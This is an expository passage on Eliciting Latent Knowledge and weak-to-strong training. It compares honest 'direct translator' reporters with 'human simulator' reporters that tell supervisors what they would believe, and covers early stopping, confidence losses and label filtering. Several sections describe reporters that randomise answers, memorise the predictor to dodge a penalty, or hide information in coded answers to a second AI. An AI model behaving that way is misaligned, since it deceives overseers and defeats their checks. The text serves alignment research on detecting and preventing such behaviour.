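The predictor uses these rules. It keeps a probability for every possible history of the grid, discards the histories that conflict with its observations, and uses the rest to predict what comes next. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they explain the changing counts with a short list of objects. One kind has size 4 and stays still, another has size 5 and moves diagonally, and a third has size 13 and moves along the rows or columns. They call anything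 confusing "active" or "stable", and active regions sometimes settle into one of the known objects or emit one.

Suppose someone asks how likely a size-5 object is to be at a certain place at a certain time. The direct translator looks up the object's cell pattern and adds up the probabilities of every history in which that pattern appears there at that time. The human simulator converts each history into block counts, works out which objects a person would infer from those counts, and reports the probability the person would give.

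Most of the translator's complexity comes from storing the cell patterns, and it grows in proportion to their size. Most of the simulator's complexity comes from the rules for how objects behave, which Christiano and colleagues argue grows more slowly than the number of cells. A large spaceship takes more cells to draw than a small one, but the rule "moves diagonally at speed 1" is the same length for both.

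They give no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the box that contains each object has n cells. The translator stores five patterns at one bit per cell, which takes 5n bits. The simulator takes 1,600 bits for the list of objects and the method of inference, plus 20√n bits for details that grow slowly with the size of the box.

| Box around each object | Translator | Simulator | Simpler reporter |
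|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 (n = 25) | 125 bits | 1,700 bits | translator |
| 20 × 20 (n = 400) | 2,000 bits | 2,000 bits | neither |
| 100 × 100 (n = 10,000) | 50,000 bits | 3,600 bits | simulator |

A reporter that answers questions about only one object needs to store one pattern, which takes n bits. The simulator still needs its full list, because active regions can turn into any of the objects. The crossing point is now about 2,600 cells instead of 400. The argument also assumes that the patterns have no shorter description. If a 100 by 100 spaceship consisted of one small piece repeated many times, the translator could store the piece and the repetition rule, and the crossing point would increase again.

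### When the labeller is a neural network

The counterexample applies to a weak-to-strong experiment only if reproducing the supervisor's answers takes a smaller change to the student than reporting the truth does. This seems unlikely at first, because the supervisor is a large neural network. The Qwen model that supervised Llama 3 8B in EleutherAI's experiments has half a billion parameters. A rank-8 update to 128 matrices of the size described above contains about 8.4 million numbers, roughly a sixtieth as many, which is too few to store a copy of the supervisor.

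But the student doesn't need a copy of the supervisor, because it only has to predict the supervisor's labels on one task. If the supervisor goes wrong on every question containing "not", a tiny update is enough to imitate it perfectly. The difficulty of imitation depends on the length of the shortest rule that reproduces the labels, given what the student already represents. A real model's errors probably follow longer rules than the errors Burns and colleagues planted on long questions, since students copied the real errors more slowly.

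What the student already represents can change the comparison. Christiano and colleagues note that a predictor that is good at forecasting the world must already contain a good model of how people behave, and that a reporter trained together with the predictor would almost inevitably reuse it. The simulator would then need little new machinery. They set this case aside because a reporter that models people from scratch makes a more general counterexample, but it matters for small updates. Reusing an existing model of people would require only small changes to the pretrained weights, so penalizing distance from those weights would do little to discourage a future model from imitating human supervisors. GPT-4 probably has no such model of its small supervisors, so early stopping and small updates may look safer in these experiments than they would be with people giving the labels.

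The ELK argument also implies that if the supervisor stays fixed while the student grows, imitation should stay roughly as difficult while translation gets harder, making imitation relatively easier. The published results mostly go the other way. Larger students agree less with their supervisors' errors, and on the language tasks they recover more of the performance gap.

Another experiment by Burns and colleagues bears more directly on how hard translation is. On seven language tasks, they compared fine-tuning with *few-shot prompting*, in which the model's input includes five questions with correct answers and its weights stay fixed. Prompting did badly for most model sizes but improved sharply with scale, and for the largest models it rivalled fine-tuning on many tasks. Five examples specify a task very briefly, so if they are enough, the model must already represent the concept in a form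 that is easy to find. This became more true as the models grew. Five examples labelled by a weak supervisor worked less well than five correct ones, but with the largest students they were also competitive with plain fine-tuning.

These results are evidence against the condition for language tasks at the sizes tested. They do not cover the case that most worries Christiano and colleagues, in which the predictor's concepts grow steadily less like ours. The models in these experiments varied in size, but they all learned from the same human-written text, so the larger models' concepts may have been no less like the labeller's.

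### What early stopping gained, and who chose when to stop

Burns and colleagues tested the reward-modelling students against correct labels throughout training to measure how much accuracy they lost by training too long. Stopping at the best point typically raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points compared with the end of training. They add that noisy evaluations may slightly inflate the best scores, since the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be a lucky one. When student and supervisor were close in size, accuracy usually kept rising to the end, so stopping early would not have helped.

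The gain was larger on the language datasets, at about 15 points over the end of training. There, Burns and colleagues also tried stopping according to the student's accuracy on held-out *weak* labels, which does not require correct labels. This rule did about 10 points worse than stopping at the best moment according to correct labels, so it gained only about 5 points. They describe stopping on correct labels as cheating and do not count it as a valid method.

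The weak-label rule probably does poorly because the held-out labels contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels. In ordinary machine learning, held-out data show when a model has begun to memorise its training examples, because memorised answers don't help on new ones. But a supervisor's systematic errors carry over to new questions, so a student that learns them scores better on held-out weak labels. The rule therefore lets training continue as the student gets better at imitating the supervisor.

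This affects how to read the plain fine-tuning results, since the language-task runs used the weak-label stopping rule by default and the chess runs used no early stopping. Burns and colleagues also report that larger students copied fewer errors "despite" training without early stopping, which seems to conflict with their description of the language-task settings. If the rule did apply to those students, early stopping may partly explain why they copied fewer errors.

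ELK is an even less favourable setting for early stopping. A trainer could find the stopping point that gives the best answers on easy questions and still not know which reporter she has, because both reporters answer those questions the same way.

Other ways of keeping the update small have had less success. Burns and colleagues ran preliminary tests of methods similar to three from earlier research: fine-tuning only some of the layers, averaging the weights of several models, and limiting how much fine-tuning distorts the pretrained features. They found no strong results, though they expected that more thorough attempts might do better. Their linear probes were about as restricted as students can be and still copied their supervisors closely, which suggests one reason why a small update may not be enough. A restriction helps only if it prevents the student from imitating its supervisor,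 or at least makes imitation harder to learn than reporting the truth.

### Theories in which stopping early produces the gain

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, study two-layer networks with a random, fixed bottom layer, so only the top layer learns. The teacher has few units and the student has many. They show that the student can outperform its teacher without pretraining, because of its size alone. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, use the same training procedure and derive formulas for the error at every stopping time.

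In their setup, the teacher learns the true function as well as its size allows. The student then starts from zero and learns from the teacher's answers. Any function of the inputs can be broken into components, somewhat as a sound can be broken into pure tones, and the student learns each component at its own speed. After training for time t, it has learned a fraction

1 − e^(−ψt)

of the teacher's version of a component, where ψ is the speed for that component. With unlimited time the fraction reaches 1 for every component, and the student is an exact copy of the teacher, errors included.

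A made-up example with two components shows why stopping early helps. In the fast component, with ψ = 1, the truth has size 1 and the teacher gets it right. In the slow component, with ψ = 0.01, the truth is zero, but the teacher makes an error of size 0.3. The teacher's squared error is therefore 0.09.

| Stopping time | Fraction of truth learned | Fraction of the error copied | Student's squared error |
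|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.135 |
| t = 5 | 99% | 5% | 0.0003 |
| t = 500 | 100% | 99% | 0.089 |

A student that stops training at t = 1 does worse than the teacher because it has not learned enough of the truth. One that stops at t = 5 has learned nearly all the truth and almost none of the error. By t = 500, the student has also learned the teacher's mistakes.

Early stopping favours reporters that are fast to learn, much as a simplicity preference in ELK favours reporters that are simple. It favours the truth if the student learns the components containing the truth quickly and those containing the teacher's errors slowly. The breaker would reply with a case in which the student learns the errors faster than some of the truth, so that no stopping time removes the errors and keeps all of the truth.

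Oliveira and Paquette prove a limit on how much the student can improve on its teacher, and work out when the student reaches it. If the true function has size 1 and the teacher's squared error is 0.01, the student's cannot fall below 0.0001, the square of the teacher's. Medvedev and colleagues had proved a similar limit. Oliveira and Paquette's targets are functions on a sphere, made of components whose *degree* measures how rapidly they vary. High-degree components are slower to learn, and a teacher needs more units to represent them. For simple targets, a well-chosen stopping time brings the student's error down to the order of the limit. If the teacher has enough units to represent every component of the target, the student improves greatly on the teacher over a range of stopping times, though its error does not always fall to the square of the teacher's.

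Two of their examples show what can go wrong when a target mixes components. Let d be the number of input dimensions.

- A teacher with d³ units learns a target that is mostly of degree two, with a share of about 1/d in degree four. The teacher can represent the first part but not the second, so its error is about 1/d. The student's error stays at about 1/d too, whenever training stops, because the labels contain almost nothing about the missing part.
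- A teacher with d⁵ units can represent both parts, and the degree-four share is now only about 1/d⁵. The teacher's error is about 1/d³, so the best conceivable student would have an error of about 1/d⁶. The best stopping time achieves only 1/d⁵. By the time the student has learned the small degree-four part, it has also copied the teacher's degree-four errors about the main part.

The best time to stop therefore depends on the target, which a trainer without correct labels doesn't know. Oliveira and Paquette also assume an infinitely wide student, and their results for the networks themselves rely on the unproved assumption that the random features behave like Gaussian ones. Simulations with up to 28 dimensions matched the formulas closely.

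These models differ from ELK in a more basic way, because the student starts from zero and has no latent knowledge to elicit. It improves on its teacher by filtering out mistakes, but Oliveira and Paquette stress that it cannot recover what the teacher could not represent. A pretrained language model may be able to, since it knows things its supervisor doesn't. But the theory shows that a student can close much of the gap through early stopping without reporting any knowledge of its own, so a higher PGR from early stopping is weak evidence that training has found something like a direct translator.

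Weight penalties can produce a similar gain. Oliveira and Paquette cite work by Moniri and Hassani on ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights. In that work, the student can outperform its teacher because its penalty suits the problem better than the teacher's does.

The gain does not always come from stopping early. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that its source can depend on the amount of data. When data are abundant, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training and may get worse if it continues. At the right moment it gives the true answer on every training example, including those the teacher labelled wrongly. When data are scarce, the student improves through *benign overfitting*, in which a model fits even the wrong labels but still answers new questions well. With too little data, the overfitting becomes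 harmful and the gain disappears. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) finds a similar split in a model where the teacher's labels are barely better than guesses. Depending on the setting, the student either succeeds or does no better than guessing. The active-bottleneck theory mentioned earlier also obtains a gain from a student that trains to convergence.

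### Penalising computation time

Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising the reporter for how long it takes to answer. The human simulator has to reason through the whole human model even for a single question, whereas the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. Adding running time to the loss should therefore favour the direct translator.

A large predictor is also a problem here. If it has 10¹³ variables, answering almost any question may require consulting many of them, which is slow even if each is quick to check. In the Game of Life, the translator has to check every cell of a pattern, while the human simulator works with counts that get coarser as the objects get bigger, so beyond some size the simulator is faster.

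The comparison is less one-sided for running time than for complexity, because the simulator's running time is not fixed. The version left after the earlier rounds of the game does the best inference it can in the human model, which takes more work in hard situations. The translator can reuse inference that the predictor already does, and this advantage might grow with the predictor.

The breaker replies that the training questions may never be hard enough for this to matter. Some inferences, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, are practically impossible, but the predictor can't make them either, so questions about them would give the trainer no reason to prefer one reporter over the other. The builder needs questions that the predictor can answer, that are slow to answer by human reasoning, and for which translation is the easiest way to save time. Christiano and colleagues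 cannot rule out that somebody could build such a dataset, and they regard this counterexample as much less discouraging than the earlier ones. They would also accept a partial success. If translation were a useful shortcut on some questions, the best reporter would have to contain a translator, even if it did not always answer honestly, and researchers might be able to extract that translator.

Applying this to weak-to-strong training is an interpretation, and in the usual setup the penalty has no effect, because a fine-tuned classifier does the same amount of computation for every question, whether it reports the truth or imitates its supervisor. Christiano and colleagues note that the method works only if the reporter's parameters control how long it runs. If the student's running time could vary, the penalty could favour either behaviour. The supervisor is small, so running something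 like it inside the student would take little computation, and a smaller share of the total as the student grew. But if the student works out the true answer while reading the question, reporting it would take almost no extra computation. A related ELK strategy penalises the reporter for using the late stages of the predictor's computation, which is closer to experiments that read answers from a model's earlier layers.

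### Penalising reporters that fit many predictors

The direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might check for a diamond in the room by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, and it would produce gibberish if attached to a predictor that arranged its variables differently. The human simulator reads only the variables that represent the video and the actions, so it would still give sensible-looking answers with any predictor that represented those in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose penalising a reporter according to the number of predictors it works well with.

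Nobody can count all possible predictors, so the penalty is based on an estimate of how hard it is to find another one. During training, a second optimisation searches for the simplest alternative predictor whose predictions a person judges to fit the reporter's answers. The simpler that predictor is, the higher the penalty, because if only complicated predictors fit, the reporter's parameters must contain a good deal of information about the real one.

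This can reverse the result of a plain complexity penalty. Suppose, for illustration, that the predictor takes 10,000 bits to describe, the simulator 1,000 and the translator 3,000. A plain penalty favors the simulator. But suppose 2,500 of the translator's bits also describe the predictor, since explaining how the two models correspond involves explaining much of how the predictor works. Then the predictor and the simulator together take 11,000 bits, while the predictor and the translator take 10,500.

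The breaker responds with a simulator that memorises the predictor. Before answering a question, it checks one randomly chosen detail of the predictor. If the detail is as expected, it answers as a human would, and otherwise it gives a nonsense answer. Because this reporter works with only one predictor, it avoids the penalty. The check takes hardly any time, and the reporter needs extra space only to store the predictor's description.

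That amount is small if the predictor is large but simple to describe, as in the Game of Life, where three rules govern any number of cells. With 100 by 100 objects, the invented simulator above needs 3,600 bits, and storing the rules might add 50. The translator needs 50,000, and its patterns can't save more than the few bits needed to describe the predictor. Christiano and colleagues consider the question open because a realistic predictor would also have to include how the world starts out, including what people are like, and that would take a great deal of space. They think the penalty has significant promise where the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which they believe is the usual case. The penalty also has practical weaknesses. The search has to rule out a predictor that predicts with certainty that nothing interesting will ever happen, because it would fit almost any reporter,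 and a reporter might learn to make the search fail.

A large language model looks more like the hopeful case than the Game of Life. It applies the same weights to every word it reads, but there are billions of them and no short set of rules is known to generate them, so a description of the model would be long. The condition for this counterexample therefore probably fails for the models in weak-to-strong experiments. Unfortunately, the penalty is hard to try on them, because it relies on a reporter that the trainer can separate from the predictor and test against alternatives, while ordinary fine-tuning merges the two into a single set of weights. None of the improvements Burns and colleagues proposed uses this penalty or the one on computation time, and it is unclear whether anyone else has tried either on a weakly supervised student.

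## The confidence loss and the idea of discounting labels the model disputes

Early stopping and small updates limit how closely the student fits all labels equally, right or wrong. Burns and colleagues got their best results on the language tasks with the auxiliary confidence loss, which mainly reduces the influence of labels that contradict the student's current answer. If a large pretrained model is often right where its supervisor is wrong, its disagreement with a label is some evidence that the label is wrong, though the strength of that evidence depends on the student's initial state.

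### The mixed loss

The confidence loss keeps the cross-entropy to the weak label and adds a second cross-entropy, to the student's own answer. For a yes-or-no question x, let f(x) be the probability the student gives to "yes" and f_w(x) the probability the weak supervisor gave. The loss is

(1 − α) × CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α × CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

where CE is cross-entropy and α is the weight on the student's own answer. The quantity f̂_t(x) is the student's current prediction rounded to a plain yes or no, so it is 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. With α at 0, this is plain fine-tuning.

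The two terms add up to a single cross-entropy with a mixed target:

CE(f(x), (1 − α) × f_w(x) + α × f̂_t(x))

In effect, the student trains on a mix of the supervisor's labels and its own. Burns and colleagues note that this resembles self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, and entropy minimisation, which pushes a model towards confident predictions. Both are older techniques for learning from data with few labels.

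In each training batch, Burns and colleagues set the threshold t so that exactly half of the student's predictions lie above it. With a threshold fixed at 50%, a student that leaned towards "yes" on every question would round all its answers to "yes", and the loss would drive it to say "yes" to everything. The moving threshold prevents this, but it relies on the experimenters knowing that about half the correct answers are "yes", which they had arranged. It made little difference for most pairs of models and datasets, though it helped a lot in a few cases. It also introduces some errors, because a random batch of 32 questions from a balanced dataset typically has about two more or two fewer "yes" answers than 16. The threshold then rounds that many questions to the wrong side, even if the student ranks every question correctly.

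ELK can't rely on such a balance, because the vault's owner doesn't know how often the diamond is gone. For unbalanced tasks, Burns and colleagues suggest estimating the proportion from the weak supervisor's predictions. In the vault, the weak supervisors are the people the camera fools, so their predictions would leave out the thefts it hides.

The weight α starts at 0 and rises linearly over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The warm-up presumably gives the student time to learn what the task is from the weak labels, since its early predictions may reflect little of what it knows.

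### A disputed label and an agreed one

Suppose the supervisor labels an answer "no" with complete certainty, so f_w(x) = 0, while the student gives "yes" a probability of 80%. If the threshold is 50%, the student's answer rounds to 1 and the mixed target is (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the target, so the student minimizes the loss by giving "yes" a probability of α.

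At α = 0.5, the pull of the supervisor's label and the pull of the student's own answer cancel at 50%, so training lowers the student's probability for its answer from 80% to 50% instead of to 0. At α = 0.75, the probability stops at 75%, and the student keeps its answer.

If the supervisor had also said "yes", both parts of the loss would have had the same target and the student would have moved towards 100% whatever the value of α. The difference between the target and the prediction gives the strength of the push on the student's raw score, the number that the S-shaped function turns into a probability. For a student at 80%, the pushes are:

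| Supervisor's probability of "yes" | Plain fine-tuning (α = 0) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (certain "no") | −0.80 | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| 0.3 (probably "no") | −0.50 | −0.15 | +0.025 |
| 1 (certain "yes") | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

The middle row is closer to the real experiments, since the weak labels on the language tasks were probabilities. At α = 0.75, a student that favors "yes" becomes slightly more confident in that answer when the weak label is an uncertain "no".

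There is a second place where the student can come to rest. If its probability falls below the threshold, its own rounded answer switches to "no", the target drops to 0, and nothing opposes the supervisor any more. At α = 0.5 with a certain label, the student settles right at the edge, where a small disturbance can tip it over. At 0.75 it has some margin. Which resting place it reaches depends largely on which side of the threshold it is on while α is rising. (This treats each question separately. In a real network the same weights serve every question, so the agreed labels also move the student's answers on disputed ones.)

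The confidence loss reduces the penalty for disagreeing with the labels, but imitating the supervisor still gives a lower loss. The invented supervisor is wrong on every question containing "not", a fifth of the total. Suppose its labels are all certain. A truthful student that gives the correct answer a probability of 75% on those questions has a plain cross-entropy of 1.39 on each, which the confidence loss at α = 0.75 reduces to 0.56. Its average loss over all questions is about 0.11. The imitator matches every label with near certainty, so both terms of its loss are close to 0. A search over all possible students for the lowest loss would still return the imitator, so the method relies on training starting near the truthful student and staying there.

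### When the student's answer is the better bet

Let u be the student's accuracy at some point in training, s the supervisor's accuracy, and d the share of questions on which they disagree. On a yes-or-no question exactly one of them is right in each dispute. The questions that both get right count equally towards u and s, so u − s is the share of questions that only the student gets right minus the share that only the supervisor gets right. Those two shares add up to d, which means the student is right in a fraction

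1/2 + (u − s) / (2d)

of the disputes. If the student is 80% accurate, the supervisor 65%, and they disagree on 25% of questions, the student is right in 80% of the disputes. If the student is 75% accurate, the supervisor 79%, and they disagree on 20%, the student is right in only 40%. Discounting disputed labels is therefore a good bet on average only if the student is already more accurate than its supervisor when the discount takes effect.

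The confidence loss does not help with questions that both models get wrong. The student does not dispute the wrong label on these questions, so the loss trains it on that label at full strength.

The loss should strengthen whichever answer the student favors by the end of the warm-up. It will probably do badly when the student starts out poor, when the student and supervisor make the same mistakes, or when the student's first answer is a common human error. For example, someone who believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon will label the claim true. A student that learned the same error from its pretraining text will give the same label, and the loss will make it more confident. If a better-informed person labels the claim false, the loss will discount the correct label.

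The human simulator is an extreme version of this. If a future model by default gives the answer a person would likely give, its answers will seldom conflict with the human labels, and the confidence loss will have almost no disputed labels to discount.

### Discarding labels that surprise the model

The confidence loss can be read as similar to a suggestion by Christiano and colleagues for handling labelling errors. Labelling a billion examples with extreme care would be too expensive, so they propose looking for the few labels that push the reporter towards simulating a human. If the trainer has held-out situations in which an honest reporter and a human simulator would give different answers, she can estimate how much each training label affects the reporter's answers there, for example with influence functions, which approximate the effect of removing one example without retraining the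 model. If a handful of labels have an outsized effect, she can discard them or relabel them more carefully.

Both methods use the model to find doubtful labels, and both depend on the model already leaning towards honesty. Christiano and colleagues do not state this as a strict requirement, but their optimism depends on it. They say we would be in a good position if the learning procedure favours the honest reporter and only a tiny fraction of the data supports the simulator, because the two would then differ in a way that an algorithm could exploit.

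The two methods identify bad labels differently. The ELK suggestion is to look for labels that change the reporter's answers elsewhere, which works when errors are rare but would probably miss a weak supervisor's systematic errors. If 200 of 1,000 labels teach the student to answer questions containing "not" incorrectly, removing any one of them leaves 199 that teach the same rule, so none appears especially influential. The confidence loss compares each label with the student's own answer, so it can discount all 200 at once. But it replaces part of each disputed label with the student's answer without anyone rechecking the question.

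The breaker can reply with a reporter that starts out favouring simulation. The vault operator described earlier plans a trick the watchers will not notice and then labels the outcome truthfully. Her label, "the camera was hacked", is the kind of example that pushes a simulator towards honesty. A reporter that already answers like a watcher would treat it as an outlier. A trainer who checked the label again might keep it, but the confidence loss includes no such check and would discount it. In an experiment, a student with this failure would reject its supervisor's correct labels and end up less accurate than one trained without the confidence loss.

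An EleutherAI experiment came closer to the ELK suggestion by removing the suspect labels. EleutherAI trained simple classifiers on the weak labels, using the internal activations of the pretrained Llama 3 8B as input. One classifier judged each example by the labels of the 50 most similar examples, and another was a logistic regression. EleutherAI then dropped the 10% of examples on which a classifier disagreed most strongly with the supervisor and fine-tuned the student on the rest. It also tried a published noise filter, TopoFilter, which removed more than 10% of the examples on seven datasets. All of these methods did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, as did training the student on the classifiers' predictions instead of the weak labels.

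The classifiers learned from the same weak labels they were supposed to check, which may explain the result. A classifier that has learned a systematic error will not flag labels that contain it. It may instead flag some hard questions that the supervisor got right, which are probably among the more useful examples. However, EleutherAI's filters did not measure influence on disputed situations, so the result is stronger evidence against this way of spotting bad labels than against the ELK suggestion itself.

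### Rewarding answers that vary

The *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center's early 2022 contest for new ELK strategies, describe a family of proposals that, like the confidence loss, try to move the reporter away from the labeller's answer without requiring the trainer to know the correct one. For example, the footage may look identical whether the diamond is safe or a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. A human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, but a direct translator does not. The trainer could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary, measuring either how hard the answers are to predict or how much they change when the predictor's internal state changes.

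A reporter that randomises defeats this. Suppose that in 30% of the situations that look safe on camera, someone has hacked the camera, and that a well-informed person watching would also put the chance of hacking at 30%. The bad reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to sample a scenario from the human's beliefs. It reports "hacked" in 30% of cases, regardless of whether hacking happened. Its answers vary exactly as much as the translator's, so it earns the same reward. But they are right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while always answering "safe" would be right 70% of the time. Wherever the human simulator is much simpler than the translator, the randomising version is too, since it adds only a seed.

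The link with the confidence loss is also an interpretation, and a loose one. The main term rewards definite answers, but a reporter could give the same definite answer every time. The moving threshold does require variety, because half of the student's rounded answers in every batch must be "yes". However, this variety is across different questions, while the contest proposals were meant to produce variety across situations that look the same to a person.

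The randomising counterexample also depends on some questions having no labels. ELK's training data covers only questions people are sure about, so the reporter can invent answers to the rest. A weak supervisor labels every question. With α at 0.75 and fully confident labels, a student that answered at random would dispute half the labels, for an average loss of about 0.28, compared with 0.11 for the truthful student in the invented example. The weak labels therefore keep the student from answering arbitrarily, at least on the kinds of question they cover, but nothing in the loss does this on new kinds of question.

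Many contestants proposed a stronger version, which rewards the reporter only if its answers are useful to a second AI, for instance in guessing the predictor's internal state. A naive randomiser does badly because its answers scramble the information. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could pass information to the second AI in code, through its choice of wording or through arbitrary answers to questions people are unsure about. Contestants tried to prevent this by allowing only short answers and requiring them to be consistent. The reporter could still choose some answers arbitrarily, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. In cases of suspected tampering, it could also use its answer about whether tampering took place as part of the code.

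A student that only answers yes or no has little room for codes of that kind. But the weakness of the simpler proposal also applies to measuring success. A student that often disagrees with its supervisor may be correcting the supervisor's mistakes, or its answers may just be noisy, so low agreement is a good sign only if accuracy has also risen.

### Results on the language tasks

On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. On many of the 22 datasets, the student nearly matched the strong ceiling model, even with the weakest supervisors. With smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

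The exceptions fit fairly well with the idea that discounting disputed labels helps when the student is more accurate than its supervisor. The loss helped little or did harm when the two models were close in size, which is when the student is least likely to be much more accurate. The same happened on datasets where larger models did worse than smaller ones even after training on correct labels. The larger student's own answers were presumably a poor guide on those datasets.

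It is less clear how much of the improvement for the largest students comes from what they know. Burns and colleagues gave those students the higher weight of 0.75, so student size and loss strength changed together. When a student disputes a label given with full confidence, a weight of 0.5 moves its prediction to 50%, while 0.75 lets it keep its answer, so the weight alone could account for part of the improvement.

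Measurements of agreement suggest that the loss works as intended. Students trained with it agreed with their supervisors much less, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. In a handful of the most successful cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched its supervisor's labels, though it had trained only on those labels. Students trained with the loss also lost less performance from training too long. When the gap between the models was large, choosing when to stop using correct labels instead of weak ones raised PGR by about 15 points with plain fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

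The confidence loss mostly failed on altered tasks in which each question states what the supervisor thinks. Plain fine-tuning recovers almost nothing on these tasks, and the confidence loss had an average PGR of 0.046, compared with around 0.8 on the original questions. Results varied widely between tasks, with a real improvement on several. The overall failure is what one would expect if the supervisor's answer becomes the student's first answer. The warm-up may have contributed, since the student trains mostly on weak labels early on and needs very little training to learn to copy an opinion printed in the question.

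Burns and colleagues report these gains for language tasks, but they got their best results on chess and reward modelling with other methods. EleutherAI interprets their findings as showing that the loss does not work on chess. Part of the reason may be that the moving threshold makes sense only when there are few possible answers, and a chess position has dozens of legal moves.

Some variants avoid the threshold. In one, Burns and colleagues multiplied the supervisor's and the student's probabilities for each answer and rescaled the results to add up to 1. If the student gives "yes" 80% and the supervisor 10%, the products are 0.08 for "yes" and 0.18 for "no", so the target for "yes" is about 31%. The main loss at α = 0.5 would have set it at 55%. The target can therefore favor a confident supervisor's answer even when the student is fairly confident in the other one. This version beat plain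 fine-tuning on two language tasks in early tests but did much worse than the main loss. However, it handles each question separately, so it might extend to tasks where the model writes out an answer.

Burns and colleagues also tried pushing the student's probability away from 50%, which helped when the student was a linear probe but generally did less well than the main loss in full fine-tuning. They tested generalised cross-entropy, a loss designed for noisy data that gives a label less weight the lower the probability the model assigns to it. It did not improve on ordinary cross-entropy. Because this loss discounts disputed labels without reinforcing the student's own answer, its failure suggests that discounting alone may not be enough, though they did not tune it carefully.

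### Tests on smaller models

EleutherAI tested the confidence loss on its pair of smaller open models. Because it processed examples one at a time, it set the threshold to the median of the student's last 32 predictions, and it used α = 0.5. The loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets that left room for improvement. If the loss made no difference on average, the probability of gains this consistent would be 13.5% by one statistical test and 7.9% by another, so EleutherAI concludes that there is only weak evidence of a benefit on a typical dataset.

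"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tested two other losses. One used the student's own probability in place of the rounded answer, which turns the extra term into a penalty on uncertainty. When the student gives "yes" a probability of 55%, this loss pushes it towards "yes" by only about 0.05 before weighting, compared with 0.45 for the rounded version, so undecided students tend to stay undecided. The other loss trained the student only on questions where its probability was within a cutoff distance of 50%, with the cutoff based on the supervisor's typical confidence. Neither was convincingly better than cross-entropy.

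EleutherAI thinks the loss may have had only a small effect because its models were small. To place them on the chart that Burns and colleagues published, it assumed that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters and that pretraining compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. The loss made little difference for Burns and colleagues in that region either. By this rule, Llama 3 8B had about 1/60,000 of GPT-4's compute and about 250 times its supervisor's. The rule is rough and probably places Llama 3 8B too low, since Meta trained it on some 15 trillion tokens, as many as its 70-billion-parameter version. If Llama 3 8B was more capable than the estimate implies, its size is a weaker explanation for the small gain. EleutherAI warns that its negative results might not carry over to larger models.

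### Errors that the two models share

The arithmetic of disputes leaves out the questions on which both models are wrong, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* gives some idea of how much they matter. Its measure of similarity, CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

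Suppose two models are each right on 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they should agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 90%, the measure is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69, and they share three-quarters of their mistakes. CAPA applies the same idea to the probabilities the models assign instead of only their top answers.

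In the study's weak-to-strong experiments, which all used the confidence loss, students that were more similar to their supervisors before training gained less, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of that correlation comes from differences in accuracy. After adjusting for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, it fell to −0.35, which is still statistically significant.

The averages also complicate the prediction that the loss should fail when the student starts out poor. Before training, the strong students were right on 75.1% of questions, and the supervisors, which had been fine-tuned on the tasks, were right on 79.2%. By the formula above, the untrained students would have been wrong in most of their disagreements with the supervisors. Yet after training they were right on 82.5%, compared with a ceiling of 86.3%. The most likely explanation is that during the warm-up, the weak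 labels teach the student enough of the task to overtake its supervisor before its own answers carry much weight. If so, the loss's success depends on the student's accuracy after the warm-up, which the study does not report. The study also had no comparison group trained without the confidence loss, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the loss.

To see where the gains came from, the study sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model got them right. Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model right, the trained student was right 71.9% of the time, so it repeated the supervisor's mistake on more than a quarter of these questions. Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, so it had learned some things from the supervisor that the ceiling model had not learned from correct labels.

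A student that always kept its own answer would get that second group of questions wrong, and a larger α brings the loss closer to training such a student. If a student could be right whenever either its supervisor or the ceiling model was, it would reach 89.2% accuracy, about three points above the ceiling. Both models were wrong on the remaining 11% of questions, and a method that relies on disagreements between them could do little there.

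Shared errors may become more common as models improve. The same study tested 130 language models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. It sorted them into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models' mistakes overlapped more, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The comparison dates from early 2025 and covers models of similar ability, whereas a weak supervisor and a strong student differ in ability by design.

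These experiments do not measure how far human supervisors' mistakes overlap with those of a model that learned from human writing. Even between models, the evidence is a correlation. Showing that similarity itself reduces the student's gains would require making a model less similar to its supervisor without making it less capable, and nobody has a reliable way to do that yet.

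## Bootstrapping through intermediate models and training a sequence of reporters

Bootstrapping narrows the gap between supervisor and student without changing the loss. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next, and so on up to the target model. Burns and colleagues trace the idea to alignment proposals that predate weak-to-strong experiments. In these proposals, people align a model only slightly more capable than themselves, use that model to align a more capable one, and repeat.

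### The procedure and its first results

With models M₁, M₂, …, Mₙ in order of size, the method goes like this:

1. Fine-tune M₁ on correct labels and have it label a fresh set of examples.
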